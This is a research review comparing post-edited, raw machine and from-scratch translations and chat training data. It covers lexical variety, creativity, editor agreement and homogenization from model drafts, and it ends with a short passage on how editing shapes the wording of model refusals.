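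Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022), in *DivEMT*, had 18 professional translators turn the same 112 English documents into six languages. In each language, one person translated a given document from scratch, another edited a draft from Google Translate, and a third edited a draft from mBART-50, an open translation model. One sentence in the collection reads, "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." These are the Dutch versions:

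| Version | Dutch | Literal meaning of the ending |
|---|---|---|
| mBART-50's draft | Binnenwaterwegen kunnen een goed thema zijn om een vakantie rond te zetten. | to set a holiday around |
| Edited draft | Binnenwaterwegen kunnen een goed thema zijn om een vakantie rond te organiseren. | to organise a holiday around |
| From scratch | Binnenlandse waterwegen kunnen een goed thema zijn voor een vakantie. | for a holiday |

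The editor replaced one verb and kept the rest of the clause. The person translating from scratch wrote something shorter. The Vietnamese editor made larger changes, turning mBART-50's draft of the same sentence into something like "travelling by inland waterway is not a bad holiday idea".

### Toral's measurements

Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017), in *Translationese and Post-editese*, proposed the name post-editese for the traits that might set post-edited translations apart from translations made from scratch. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for such traits in three existing datasets:

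| Dataset | Directions | Sentences | Text | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taraxü | German–English, English–German, Spanish–German | 240, 272, 101 | News | Light |
| IWSLT | English–German, English–French | 600 | Subtitles of talks | Light |
| Microsoft | Chinese–English | 1,000 | News | Full |

In light editing, the translator makes only the changes needed to make the translation acceptable. English–German appears in two datasets, so there are six sets of results for five translation directions.

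Toral measured lexical variety with the type-token ratio:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

Suppose a machine's draft reads, "The old man closed the door, closed the window and sat by the fire." It has 14 words, 10 of them different, so its ratio of different words to total words is 10/14, or 0.71. A person translating from scratch might write "shut the door, closed the window" instead, which makes 11 different words and a ratio of 0.79.

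The table gives the ratio for human translations and how far the other versions fell below it.

| Direction | Human translation | Post-edits | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, news | 0.26 | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| English–German, news | 0.27 | −1.8% | −3.6% |
| Spanish–German, news | 0.31 | −1.3% | −5.9% |
| English–German, talks | 0.20 | −3.9% | −10.9% |
| English–French, talks | 0.16 | −1.2% | −6.0% |
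| Chinese–English, news | 0.14 | −4.8% | −7.0% |

The post-edits were less varied than the human translations in all six cases, and the difference was statistically clear in all but Spanish–German. But the difference was small. In a 10,000-word text with 2,000 different words, a 3.9% drop would mean about 77 fewer different words.

Editors put back some of the variety that the machine had lost, but never all of it. In the five cases where the raw output had also served as the draft, they restored between 30% and 81%. (The raw Chinese–English output came from a different and better system than the drafts did.)

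On the talks, neural systems needed less correction than the older statistical ones, but their raw output was less varied, and so were the post-edits of it. Toral attributes this to machine translation favouring the solutions most frequent in its training data. Such a choice can survive editing because it isn't wrong, as with "Binnenwaterwegen", which *DivEMT*'s Dutch editor kept.

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. The ratios of 0.31 and 0.14 in the table are therefore a poor basis for comparing German and English, since one text has ten times as many sentences as the other. Comparing versions of the same source mostly avoids this problem. *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation* (2021) also cites work that found neural output less varied than human translation by two other measures, Yule's K and MTLD.

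### Density, length and word order

Toral's other measures are lexical density, length ratio and a comparison of part-of-speech sequences:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{content words}}{\text{all words}} \qquad \text{length ratio} = \frac{|\text{source length} - \text{translation length}|}{\text{source length}}$$

$$\text{perplexity difference} = PP(T, LM_{\text{source}}) - PP(T, LM_{\text{target}})$$

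Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Lengths are in characters, and a 100-character source with a 116-character translation has a length ratio of 0.16.

For the last measure, Toral replaced every word with its part of speech, such as "noun" or "verb". He then trained one small language model on part-of-speech sequences from the source language and another on sequences from the target language. $PP(T, LM)$ is the perplexity of translation $T$ under model $LM$, and the measure is the perplexity under the source-language model minus the perplexity under the target-language model. A high difference means that the translation's grammar is unlike the source language's and like the target language's. A lower difference suggests that the translation carried over the word order of the original.

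Each cell gives the change from human translation, for post-edits first and then for raw output.

| Direction | Density | Length ratio | Perplexity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, news | −1.0%, −0.8% | −38.5%, −36.9% | −13.8%, −33.7% |
| English–German, news | −2.5%, −0.7% | −33.4%, −38.5% | −11.3%, −32.3% |
| Spanish–German, news | −4.3%, −4.5% | −25.2%, −21.0% | −8.6%, −20.7% |
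| English–German, talks | −3.5%, −5.1% | −3.4%, −18.8% | −6.3%, −18.7% |
| English–French, talks | −1.2%, −0.9% | +6.7%, −10.9% | −2.0%, −11.1% |
| Chinese–English, news | −0.5%, −2.4% | −9.9%, −9.1% | −3.3%, −3.1% |

Post-edits had lower lexical density than human translations in all six cases. In three of them, post-edits also had lower density than the raw machine output, so the raw output can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps editors added articles and prepositions while repairing the grammar.

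The striking figures for length and word order all come from the Taraxü dataset, and Toral warns about that comparison. The texts were originally written in Czech. The human translators worked from the Czech, but the machines worked from German, English or Spanish versions, so there is no particular reason for the human translations to match those versions in length or word order. Without Taraxü, post-edits are clearly closer to the source in length only for Chinese–English, and the effect on word order shrinks to between 2% and 6%.

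The talks have a different flaw, because professionals did the post-editing but bilingual volunteers produced the human translations. Toral notes that non-professionals tend to translate more literally, which would hide some of the difference between post-edited and human translations, and he suggests that this explains the odd English–French length result. His finding on lexical variety is the most reliable, because the difference goes in the same direction in datasets with different flaws.

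He also assumes that more variety is better. That seems fair for news and talks, but a technical manual should use the same word for the same part every time.

### Why Daems and colleagues found nothing

Daems and colleagues studied 87 Dutch translations and 87 post-edits of eight English newspaper articles, produced by thirteen professional translators and ten master's students. The error scores of the two kinds didn't differ significantly. The researchers chose the best two texts of each kind for every article and showed them in pairs to 174 people, mostly translation students, who marked the ones they thought were post-edited. They labelled 697 of 1,392 texts correctly (50%).

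The researchers gave a classifier 55 features of each text, including word length, type-token ratio and the number of connectives, but it did no better. The best version reached 68% in cross-validation on the training texts, then got only 7 of 16 new texts right. The researchers concluded they had found no proof of post-editese.

Sixteen texts are too few to settle much. A classifier that is right 60% of the time would get seven or fewer of the 16 right in about one test in seven, and Daems and colleagues name the small dataset as a possible cause of the result. The articles were also only about 155 words long. If a text that length has 100 different words, a 3% loss of variety is three words. A reader couldn't notice that in a single article, but a count over hundreds of sentences can detect it.

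Heavier editing might be another reason, since the Dutch editors had an average edit rate of 52%, while most of Toral's post-edits were light. But his one fully edited dataset, Chinese–English, showed the largest loss of variety, so this explanation is weak. In *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?*, Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019) reasonably describe the results of the search for post-editese as mixed.

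The two findings are compatible. An edited answer may look just like one written from scratch even when a dataset of ten thousand edited answers has a narrower vocabulary. The narrower vocabulary matters to a data team because the model trains on the whole dataset.

### Evidence that post-edits are better

Green, Heer and Manning (2013) ran the best-known experiment in favour of post-editing, reported in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*. They hired 16 professional translators each for Arabic, French and German. The translators worked through 27 sentences from Wikipedia, some unaided and some with Google Translate's draft in the text box. Crowdworkers then compared the translations of each sentence and ranked the post-edits higher in all three languages. Post-editing also took less time. The post-edits were closer to the machine's draft than the unaided translations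 were, so the draft influenced the translators, but their translations still improved.

Some of the conditions may have favoured editing. The translators couldn't see the whole document or return to a sentence after submitting it, and the crowdworkers judged sentences in isolation. Such conditions can change the result. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, describe an evaluation of this type that found raw machine translation as good as human translation. When other researchers repeated it with professional translators as judges, or with whole articles, the judges rated the human translations higher.

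Their own experiment is a useful corrective in the other direction. They mixed human and machine translations in the same insurance documents, told ten in-house translators that everything was machine output, and asked them to correct errors but not style. The edit rates were as follows:

| Direction | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| German–English | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| German–French | 7.4% | 8.0% |
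| German–Italian | 3.7% | 3.8% |

Professional translators corrected nearly as much in other professionals' French and Italian translations as in the machine's. The machine translation system was trained with data from the company, so the test conditions favoured it.

For *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had fifteen translators produce Czech versions of 99 English segments. The translators edited drafts from 13 machine systems, edited an existing human translation, or worked from scratch. Reviewers who didn't know which was which then corrected the results. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the translations made from scratch scored 0.88 after review, and the edited machine drafts scored between 0.88 and 0.95. Reviewers changed one unedited machine translation less than the existing human translation (0.92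 against 0.87). They may have made fewer corrections because there were fewer errors, or because errors were harder to notice in fluent machine text. Still, these results show no sign that starting from a machine draft left reviewers more to fix.

### What readers prefer

Readers' judgements are less consistent than error counts. Toral summarises three studies of these judgements. In one, by Fiederer and O'Brien (2009), people compared post-edited and human German translations of a software manual. They rated the two equally clear, the post-edits more accurate and the human translations better in style. When they had to choose a favourite, they chose the human translations 63% of the time.

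Bowker (2009) showed two language minorities in Canada different translations of short government texts and told them how long each took to produce and how much it cost. French speakers chose the human translation 71% of the time, but half of them were language professionals, and the figure was 56% without that group. English speakers chose it 8% of the time.

In the third study, by Bowker and Buitrago Ciro (2015), Spanish-speaking immigrants chose between four versions of library texts. The human translation got 42% of the choices, the fully edited version 24%, the lightly edited version 25% and the raw output 9%. Daems and colleagues read this as a preference for human translation, because 42% is far more than 24%. Toral adds the two edited versions together, for 49%, and sees no clear preference. The two edited versions were similar and split the vote, so Toral's reading seems closer to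 what the readers wanted, though a choice between only two versions would have been a better test.

### Fewer errors and less variety at once

A text can become more accurate but less varied, because correct but common choices don't count as errors. In an invented example, a source word occurs 100 times and has two good translations. People translating from scratch use the more common one 67 times and the rarer one 30 times, and get it wrong 3 times. The machine uses the more common one 95 times and gets it wrong 5 times. An editor corrects all 5 errors, perhaps with the rarer word. The post-edited text then has no errors, compared with 3 in the human translation, but it uses the rarer word at most 5 times instead of 30. This resembles the "Certainly!" problem with greedy drafts, except that the common word here is not a fault.

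Machine translation tends to be literal, and editors correct this only slightly. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that human editors changed 52% of the segments in drafts by other people and were more likely to change literal ones, but the correlation was 0.03. A correlation that small can be statistically significant with thousands of segments, but it indicates almost no relationship between how literal a segment is and whether editors change it.

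Language models given the same job overwrote 87% to 99% of the segments. They tended to keep literal wording and rewrite freer wording, although most of the rewrites were less literal than what they replaced. So a model's high edit rate doesn't show that it changed the parts a person would have changed.

### Literary translation and creativity

Fiction is the hardest test for post-editing because so much of its value lies in the wording. *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) used Kurt Vonnegut's short story *2BR02B* and machine translation systems trained on novels. Two professional literary translators for Catalan and two for Dutch each translated half the story from scratch and post-edited the other half. Literary translators then reviewed all the versions without knowing how each was produced.

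Before that, two annotators had marked 185 places in the story that call for more than a routine solution, such as idioms, puns and slang. A solution that departs from the original, for instance by using a different image, counts as a creative shift. The score also subtracts errors, with 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 15 for a critical one, and adds a point for each solution that a reviewer singled out for praise. The story has 2,548 words, so

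$$\text{creativity} = 100\left(\frac{\text{creative shifts}}{185} - \frac{\text{error points} - \text{praise}}{2548}\right)$$

For the Catalan translation from scratch, this is $100\,(82/185 - 26/2548)$, or 43.

| Version | Catalan: shifts | Error points | Score | Dutch: shifts | Error points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82 | 31 | 43 | 79 | 75 | 41 |
| Post-edited | 65 | 66 | 33 | 63 | 221 | 25 |
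| Raw output | 15 | 416 | −8 | 26 | 528 | −7 |

The same people were less creative when they edited. In both languages, the missing creative shifts account for about nine points of the gap between the two human versions. Errors account for the rest, under two points in Catalan and almost seven in Dutch.

In this study, the post-edits also had two to three times as many error points, unlike in the studies of news and manuals. The most likely reason is that the drafts were poor. One line of the story reads, "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The machine translation into Catalan kept the negative but rendered "in my shoes" literally. The editor replaced the phrase with a natural idiom, "in my place", but dropped the negative, reversing the meaning. All three reviewers restored it.

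Editing didn't save time either. Translators averaged 220 seconds per paragraph when editing and 216 when translating from scratch. One translator compared working from the draft to wearing a corset. Catalan editors changed the draft heavily, with an edit rate of 55%, compared with 62% between the draft and a translation made without it. Even so, editing recovered only about three quarters of the creative shifts missing from the raw output.

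The study had only four translators, and neither of the Dutch ones had post-edited before. Its reviewers agreed about overall quality but often disagreed about individual errors. Still, the direction of the result was the same in both languages, and Guerberof-Arenas and Toral cite four other studies that found that post-editing constrains literary translators.

Large language models now write much better drafts. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, had 15 keen readers compare published English translations of recent novels with versions that two AI coding agents had translated, reviewed and revised without human editing. Readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 passages (68%), but after reading about 30 pages of each, they identified the machine's version only 17 times out of 30. The machine translations also varied more in quality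 within a book. An editor starting from such a draft would find few glaring mistakes and would have to notice passages that are merely adequate.

*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared language models' Italian translations of Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* with post-edited versions and a human translation. Each model gave the novel a distinct and statistically significant emotional profile, and some of the author's voice was lost. If one model drafts a whole dataset, a trait like this could run through all of it, and an editor working on one passage at a time would be unlikely to notice.

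### Post-edits as training targets

Translation researchers disagree about whether to train new systems on post-edits. Green and colleagues proposed feeding post-edits back as extra training data, in what they called a "virtuous cycle". Daems and colleagues suggested that a detector of post-editese could help keep them out of the training data, so that systems learn only from original texts and independent translations.

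To decide between them, a researcher would train two copies of a system on the same source sentences, one with post-edits and the other with translations the same people wrote from scratch. The closest existing experiments make different comparisons.

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) tested ordinary supervised fine-tuning on post-edits. This training made the post-edits more probable, but it also raised the probability of the raw machine translations, even though they were not in the training data. The fine-tuned models were no more likely than before to rank the edit above the machine translation. Training on both texts, with the edit marked as the better one, did make the models more likely to do so.

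This result is compatible with the earlier argument that training on edits makes the drafts less probable, because that argument depends on freely sampled drafts, and translation systems usually pick likely words instead. An edit and its draft also share most of their words, so whatever makes one more probable tends to make the other more probable too. Independent translations share fewer words with the draft and should raise its probability less, but this experiment didn't include them.

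Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, compared what a system can learn from post-edits with what it can learn from interactive translation, where the machine makes suggestions as the person types. Both kinds of text begin with machine help. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compared a system tuned towards standard human translations with one tuned towards paraphrases of them, and found the paraphrases more useful. Less obvious wording can therefore be a better target even when the meaning stays the same, which is a point in favour of independent translations.

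Experiments with mathematics and code suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to its own. A system trained on post-edits would probably learn quickly and translate accurately, but use a somewhat narrower vocabulary than one trained on independent translations. This is a guess based on separate pieces of evidence, and the balance between these benefits and the narrower vocabulary could change with the quality of the drafts.

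Researchers also use post-edits for automatic post-editing, where independent translations are no substitute. As *North Small Translate* explains, they give a model the source and the faulty draft and train it to produce the correction. The model needs real drafts paired with their corrections because it is learning to repair translations.

### What carries over to chat answers

The loss of variety should carry over to edited chat answers, because people who edit them also correct what is wrong and leave what is acceptable, and a model's most likely phrasing is usually acceptable. Toral's figure of 1% to 5% doesn't indicate how large the loss would be, because it covers only vocabulary, in texts where the source had already determined the content. Good answers to an open question can also differ in their examples, order, length and whether they begin by asking what the user meant. A draft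 can narrow all of these choices, and none of that narrowing would show in a type-token ratio.

Interference from the source language has no real counterpart in most chat answers. Something similar might happen when the prompt contains a text to summarise or rewrite, because an editor working from a draft that follows the original too closely would be more likely to do the same.

The good results on accuracy are harder to transfer to chat tasks. A translator can check a draft against the source sentence by sentence and notice a missing clause. Someone editing an answer about a medical symptom or a tax rule has no source text showing what the answer should include, so they have to know the subject or look it up. Green and colleagues' finding that drafts improve quality therefore applies best to chat tasks that come with something to check against, such as summaries, data extraction or code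 with tests.

The measurements need adapting too. Two translations of the same source are about equally long, so their type-token ratios are roughly comparable. Chat answers written from scratch are often much shorter than edited drafts, and the shorter text will have the higher ratio even if its author's vocabulary is no richer. A team comparing the two should cut them to the same number of words before calculating the ratios.

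## How edited data affects style and variety

Edited answers can resemble one another for two reasons. The drafts share similar stylistic patterns, and the editors come from a limited pool of contractors who share guidelines and have their own writing habits. Having people write answers from scratch removes only the first cause.

Suppose a prompt asks for a metaphor about time. In 80% of its drafts, the model compares time to a river, and the other 20% each use a different image. When contractors choose a metaphor themselves, 40% pick a thief and the rest each pick a different image. The table gives the chance that two answers by different people share a metaphor.

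| Method | Metaphors replaced | Both use the model's river | Both use the contractors' thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light editing | 10% | 52% | 0.2% |
| Heavy editing | 70% | 6% | 8% |
| Writing from scratch | no draft | 0% | 16% |

The model's draft causes more of the sameness than the editors do until they replace two thirds of the metaphors. Heavily edited answers are slightly more varied than answers written from scratch, because they mix the model's habits with the editors'. That advantage would shrink if the contractors also favored river metaphors, as the model does.

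The contractors' figures are invented, but the 80% is realistic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers used a river (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026).

The relevant percentage here is how often editors change the metaphor, which can be very different from the overall edit rate. For example, an editor can rewrite most of the words in a poem but keep its river metaphor.

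### What professional writers change

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) describes LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), the best record of what skilled editors change. LAMP contains 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, mostly literary fiction. The prompts had already told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eighteen writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a graduate degree in creative writing, made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph.

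Editors had to label each edit with a fault from a list of seven. The researchers made the list by merging 50 labels from an earlier round, in which eight writers described faults in their own words.

| Fault | Share of edits | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "seemed to hover" where "hovered" would do |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | Run-on or convoluted sentences |
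| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | Stating what the reader can infer |
| Cliché | 17% | Loneliness that settles "like a heavy blanket" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | } | Generalities in place of a scene |
| Purple prose | } 17% together | Ornate language that conveys little |
| Tense inconsistency | } | Drifting between past and present |

The writers chose "Other" only ten times. That may mean the list was complete, or that people given seven labels look only for the faults those labels describe.

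Most of the edits changed wording more than content. About 74% replaced a passage with one of similar length, 18% were mainly deletions and 8% mainly additions. Excluding deletions, 70% of the edits preserved the meaning according to an automatic similarity score, though Chakrabarty and colleagues admit that the score's cut-off is fuzzy. Editing therefore probably left a paragraph's plot and setting mostly intact.

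Some of the models' verbal habits also remained after editing. The researchers looked for grammatical patterns that were common in the model paragraphs but rare in the published human paragraphs on which the prompts were based. One pattern covers phrases such as "a mix of pride and". The writers edited 54% of its occurrences, and between 27% and 45% for four other patterns. Professionals hired to remove this kind of fault therefore left about half or more of these phrases alone, perhaps because each one is harmless by itself.

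### How far the writers agreed

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. It fell to 0.23 when passages counted as overlapping only if the writers also gave them the same label.

Even when the three writers agreed that a phrase was bad, they fixed it differently. One paragraph described numbers as "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". The first writer shortened this to "The numbers stared back", the second rewrote it so that the numbers raced one another upwards, and the third cut it. Two called the phrase a cliché and one called it redundant exposition, and both labels seem fair.

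Data teams often treat low agreement between editors as a quality problem, which is right for factual corrections. For style, Chakrabarty and colleagues regard the differences as a benefit because differing edits keep the texts from becoming uniform. A team loses that variety if it trains its editors until they all make the same change.

The edits improved the paragraphs, at least to this group's taste. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing where each version came from. Versions edited by a writer had an average rank of 1.50 (1 is best), those edited by a language model 1.99, and the originals 2.51. Nobody judged a paragraph they had edited, but the judges came from the same pool as the editors and had learned the same list of faults. Readers who enjoy ornate prose might have ranked the versions differently.

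### Models trained on the writers' edits

In a follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used an enlarged LAMP of 1,282 pairs to train two kinds of model. One kind scores text quality, and the other revises a draft by listing its weak passages, rewriting each one and inserting the revised passages into the draft.

In a test on 100 new drafts, a fine-tuned GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the scoring model discarded any revision that scored below the original. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random surviving revision and the highest-scoring revision, with 1 being best. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Most of the improvement therefore came from picking the best of up to 20 revisions, since a typical revision was only slightly better than the draft even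 after the worst had been removed.

Neither kind of model was fine-tuned on the edited paragraphs to write from a prompt alone. LAMP therefore shows how good editors change a draft, but the effect of fine-tuning a writing model on the edited text is still unknown.

The scoring model's training suggests a limit of edited data. LAMP contained only model-written paragraphs and improved versions of them, so Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 human-written paragraphs to the training set before scoring the work of award-winning authors. A writing model fine-tuned on edited drafts would have the same gap in its training data, which would include improved versions of mediocre prose but no prose that was excellent from the start.

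### Habits of the contractor pool

Human-written data has its own kind of sameness, which can be surprisingly easy to detect. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets for which crowdworkers had written questions or sentences. A few people wrote a large part of each dataset. The most prolific contributor to OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, wrote 24% of it.

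Researchers trained BERT, an early language model used for classifying text, to guess who had written each example. For the five most prolific writers in CommonsenseQA, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, where 380 people had written about 400,000 examples, it scored below 0.5.

They then tested whether a model trained on some writers' questions could answer questions by others. For OpenBookQA, they held out five different groups of five occasional contributors. Accuracy on each group was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. The individual figures are rough because each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, but accuracy was lower for all five. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only about half the groups.

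To test whether the held-out questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set. In CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, which shows that the model had needed to see how that person writes and that the questions weren't just difficult. In MNLI, moving the examples made little difference, perhaps because so many people had written them.

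These were classifiers, and this report has no equivalent experiment for chat demonstrations. The problem seems likely to carry over, since a chat model is trained to imitate the wording of its demonstrations. If one contractor writes a quarter of the answers and ends every one with a follow-up question, at least a quarter of the answers in the training set end that way. An editor with the same habit does less damage if they leave some of the drafts' endings alone. Limiting each person's share of the data is an easy precaution in both cases.

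### "Delve" and human feedback

The best-known complaint about contractors' habits is the theory that models overuse the word "delve" because the people who gave human feedback liked it. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this theory in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

Juzek and Ward had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue about 9,900 medical abstracts: the base version and the Instruct version, which had been trained on human feedback. The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. But the Instruct version had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison can't separate the effects of ratings and demonstrations. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning isn't known to cause such overuse, which is weaker than evidence that it doesn't.

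In the second part, the researchers paired 30 abstracts rich in the favoured words with versions with few of them. About 90% of the participants came from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. Across 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version rich in those words 52.4% of the time.

That difference is significant under a simple test, but the test treats every rating as independent. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. This puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split. Participants tended to reject abstracts containing "nuanced", choosing them 46.6% of the time. The researchers had removed texts with the most notorious words because of the public backlash against "delve", so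 the experiment doesn't test "delve" itself.

The experiment is at most evidence of a slight preference among people who rate finished texts, since nobody in it wrote or edited anything. One can infer that a contractor who likes a word will be slower to delete it from a draft and quicker to type it, but the experiment did not test this. There is also reason to expect a smaller effect from demonstrations than from preference training. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a word's frequency toward its frequency in the training answers, while preference training can push a favoured word well past that point. Juzek and Ward note that follow-up work has not supported the idea that "delve" comes from the contractors' dialects of English.

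### Variety when people write with a model

The effect of the draft is better established. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to write short opinion essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. This produced 100 essays of each kind.

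To compare content, they had a model summarise each essay as a list of points, then grouped nearly identical points. The figures below use one of their four settings for how similar two points must be to be grouped.

| Share that is distinct | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 11.9% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
| Five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Points made | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

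With InstructGPT, the share of repeated points rose from 5.9% to 12.3%, while the vocabulary hardly changed. The number of distinct points fell at all four settings. A team that measured only vocabulary, as much of the translation research does, would have missed most of the loss of variety.

The platform recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could tell whether the writer or InstructGPT had contributed each character. The writers' own sentences were as varied as when they worked alone. The sameness came from InstructGPT's text, which made up about a third of each essay. An editor who starts from a complete draft usually keeps much more than a third of it, and the points to make are already chosen. Edited demonstrations therefore probably lose more variety, though we can't tell from these essays how much more.

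GPT-3 supplied as much text as the model trained on human feedback, but without a significant loss of variety. Its suggestions were less alike because it hadn't had that training. Drafts from a base model might therefore produce more varied demonstrations, but editors would have to discard many of the drafts.

Recruiting a varied group of editors may add less variety to the data than one would hope. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and compose an email asking their boss for leave. Some of them saw GPT-4o's suggestions as they typed. With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. They were more likely to pick Western foods, and they described Indian festivals from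 a Western point of view. A developer that hires editors in many countries and gives them all the same draft may lose some of the differences it hired them for.

### Drafts from several models

Collecting drafts from several models may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For any two of the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

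Much of the similarity in those scores comes from answering the same question in the same chatty register. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied their answers would be.

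However, LAMP does include human texts, and its results suggest the same. Its three models came from three companies, yet all favoured the same odd phrases. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the model paragraphs. Using several models still seems worthwhile for a team that can do it cheaply, but three models shouldn't count as three independent writers.

Changing the drafting prompt may do more to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to work out which metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it, or to answer as a poet known for startling images. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The gain is modest, because the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise and more answers became hard to classify. Drafts written under a special instruction are also no longer samples of what the model would say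 to the user's plain prompt, so the words that editors keep no longer cancel out in training. That drawback is acceptable if the aim is to make the model less predictable.

### Written answers that are not independent

A buyer can't assume that answers sold as written from scratch were written without a model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three prompts as a baseline, but dropped the results because they suspected that models had written most of them. The pilot was small, and their suspicion doesn't establish how common the problem is. Vetted specialists may also be less likely to use models than anonymous crowdworkers. Still, a project that compares edited model drafts with supposedly human-written answers may have undisclosed model drafts in the second group.

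Hidden drafts are worse than disclosed ones. The buyer can't calculate their edit rate or find out which model wrote them, and that model is often not the one being trained. The contractor also had a strong incentive to edit lightly.

A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce without other measures. Recording keystrokes, as Padmakumar and He did, reveals pasted text but not text retyped from another screen. It may be more realistic to pay for editing openly and keep the drafts. If a project needs independent writing, the team can have a few contractors write under supervision, then check whether the rest of the data resembles their work.

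The other objection to written answers is that a style guide also reduces variety. If the guide tells everyone to open with a direct answer, stay under 100 words and avoid metaphors, a hundred independent writers will produce rather similar texts. But the team chose those rules and can change them, whereas nobody chose the style that edited outputs inherit from the model.

A guide can also reduce the draft's influence by naming the habits to remove, as the LAMP list did. It should probably not prescribe replacements, because if every editor has to change "delve into" to "examine", the model will learn to overuse "examine".

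### When uniform style is wanted

Uniformity is often useful. A company may want its assistant to have one recognisable tone. Programs that read a model's output need the same format every time, and a patient reading about a medicine should see the same name for it throughout. For these purposes, a common draft and a strict guide are an efficient way to get consistent data. Independent writers introduce differences that somebody then has to edit out.

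Variety matters where a prompt has many good answers, and such prompts are common. While building their test set, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify about 35,000 short English queries from real chatbot users, and it labeled three quarters of them as having more than one valid answer. Even for these prompts, the tone can be uniform while the ideas vary. A style guide might set the length and level of formality, and leave the examples, order of points and metaphors to the writer.

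A team that edits most of its data can also recover some variety by having people write a minority of the answers without a model draft. In the example about time, replacing a fifth of the lightly edited answers with human-written ones cuts the chance that two answers share a metaphor from 52% to 34%. Human-written answers help most on open-ended prompts, so the budget for them should go there.

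## How editing shapes the wording of refusals

A company may well want all its model's refusals to sound alike, but an editor who improves a refusal's tone can leave in place a wrong decision to refuse. There appears to be no published comparison of edited refusals with refusals or answers that people wrote from scratch. The evidence is indirect and comes from laboratories' accounts of their safety data and from experiments in which a model, not a person, altered the refusals.

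### The parts of a refusal

An editor can change five things: the decision to refuse, the opening words, the reason, any moral comment, and the help offered instead.

A model can refuse a request, answer it, or answer only part of it. A reply that doesn't refuse may also fail to answer. For this reason, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) scores refusal and harm separately.

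A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This phrase can obscure the reason for the refusal, which may or may not follow. "I can't" could mean that the model is unable to help or that it shouldn't. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) bases its categories of refusal on this distinction.

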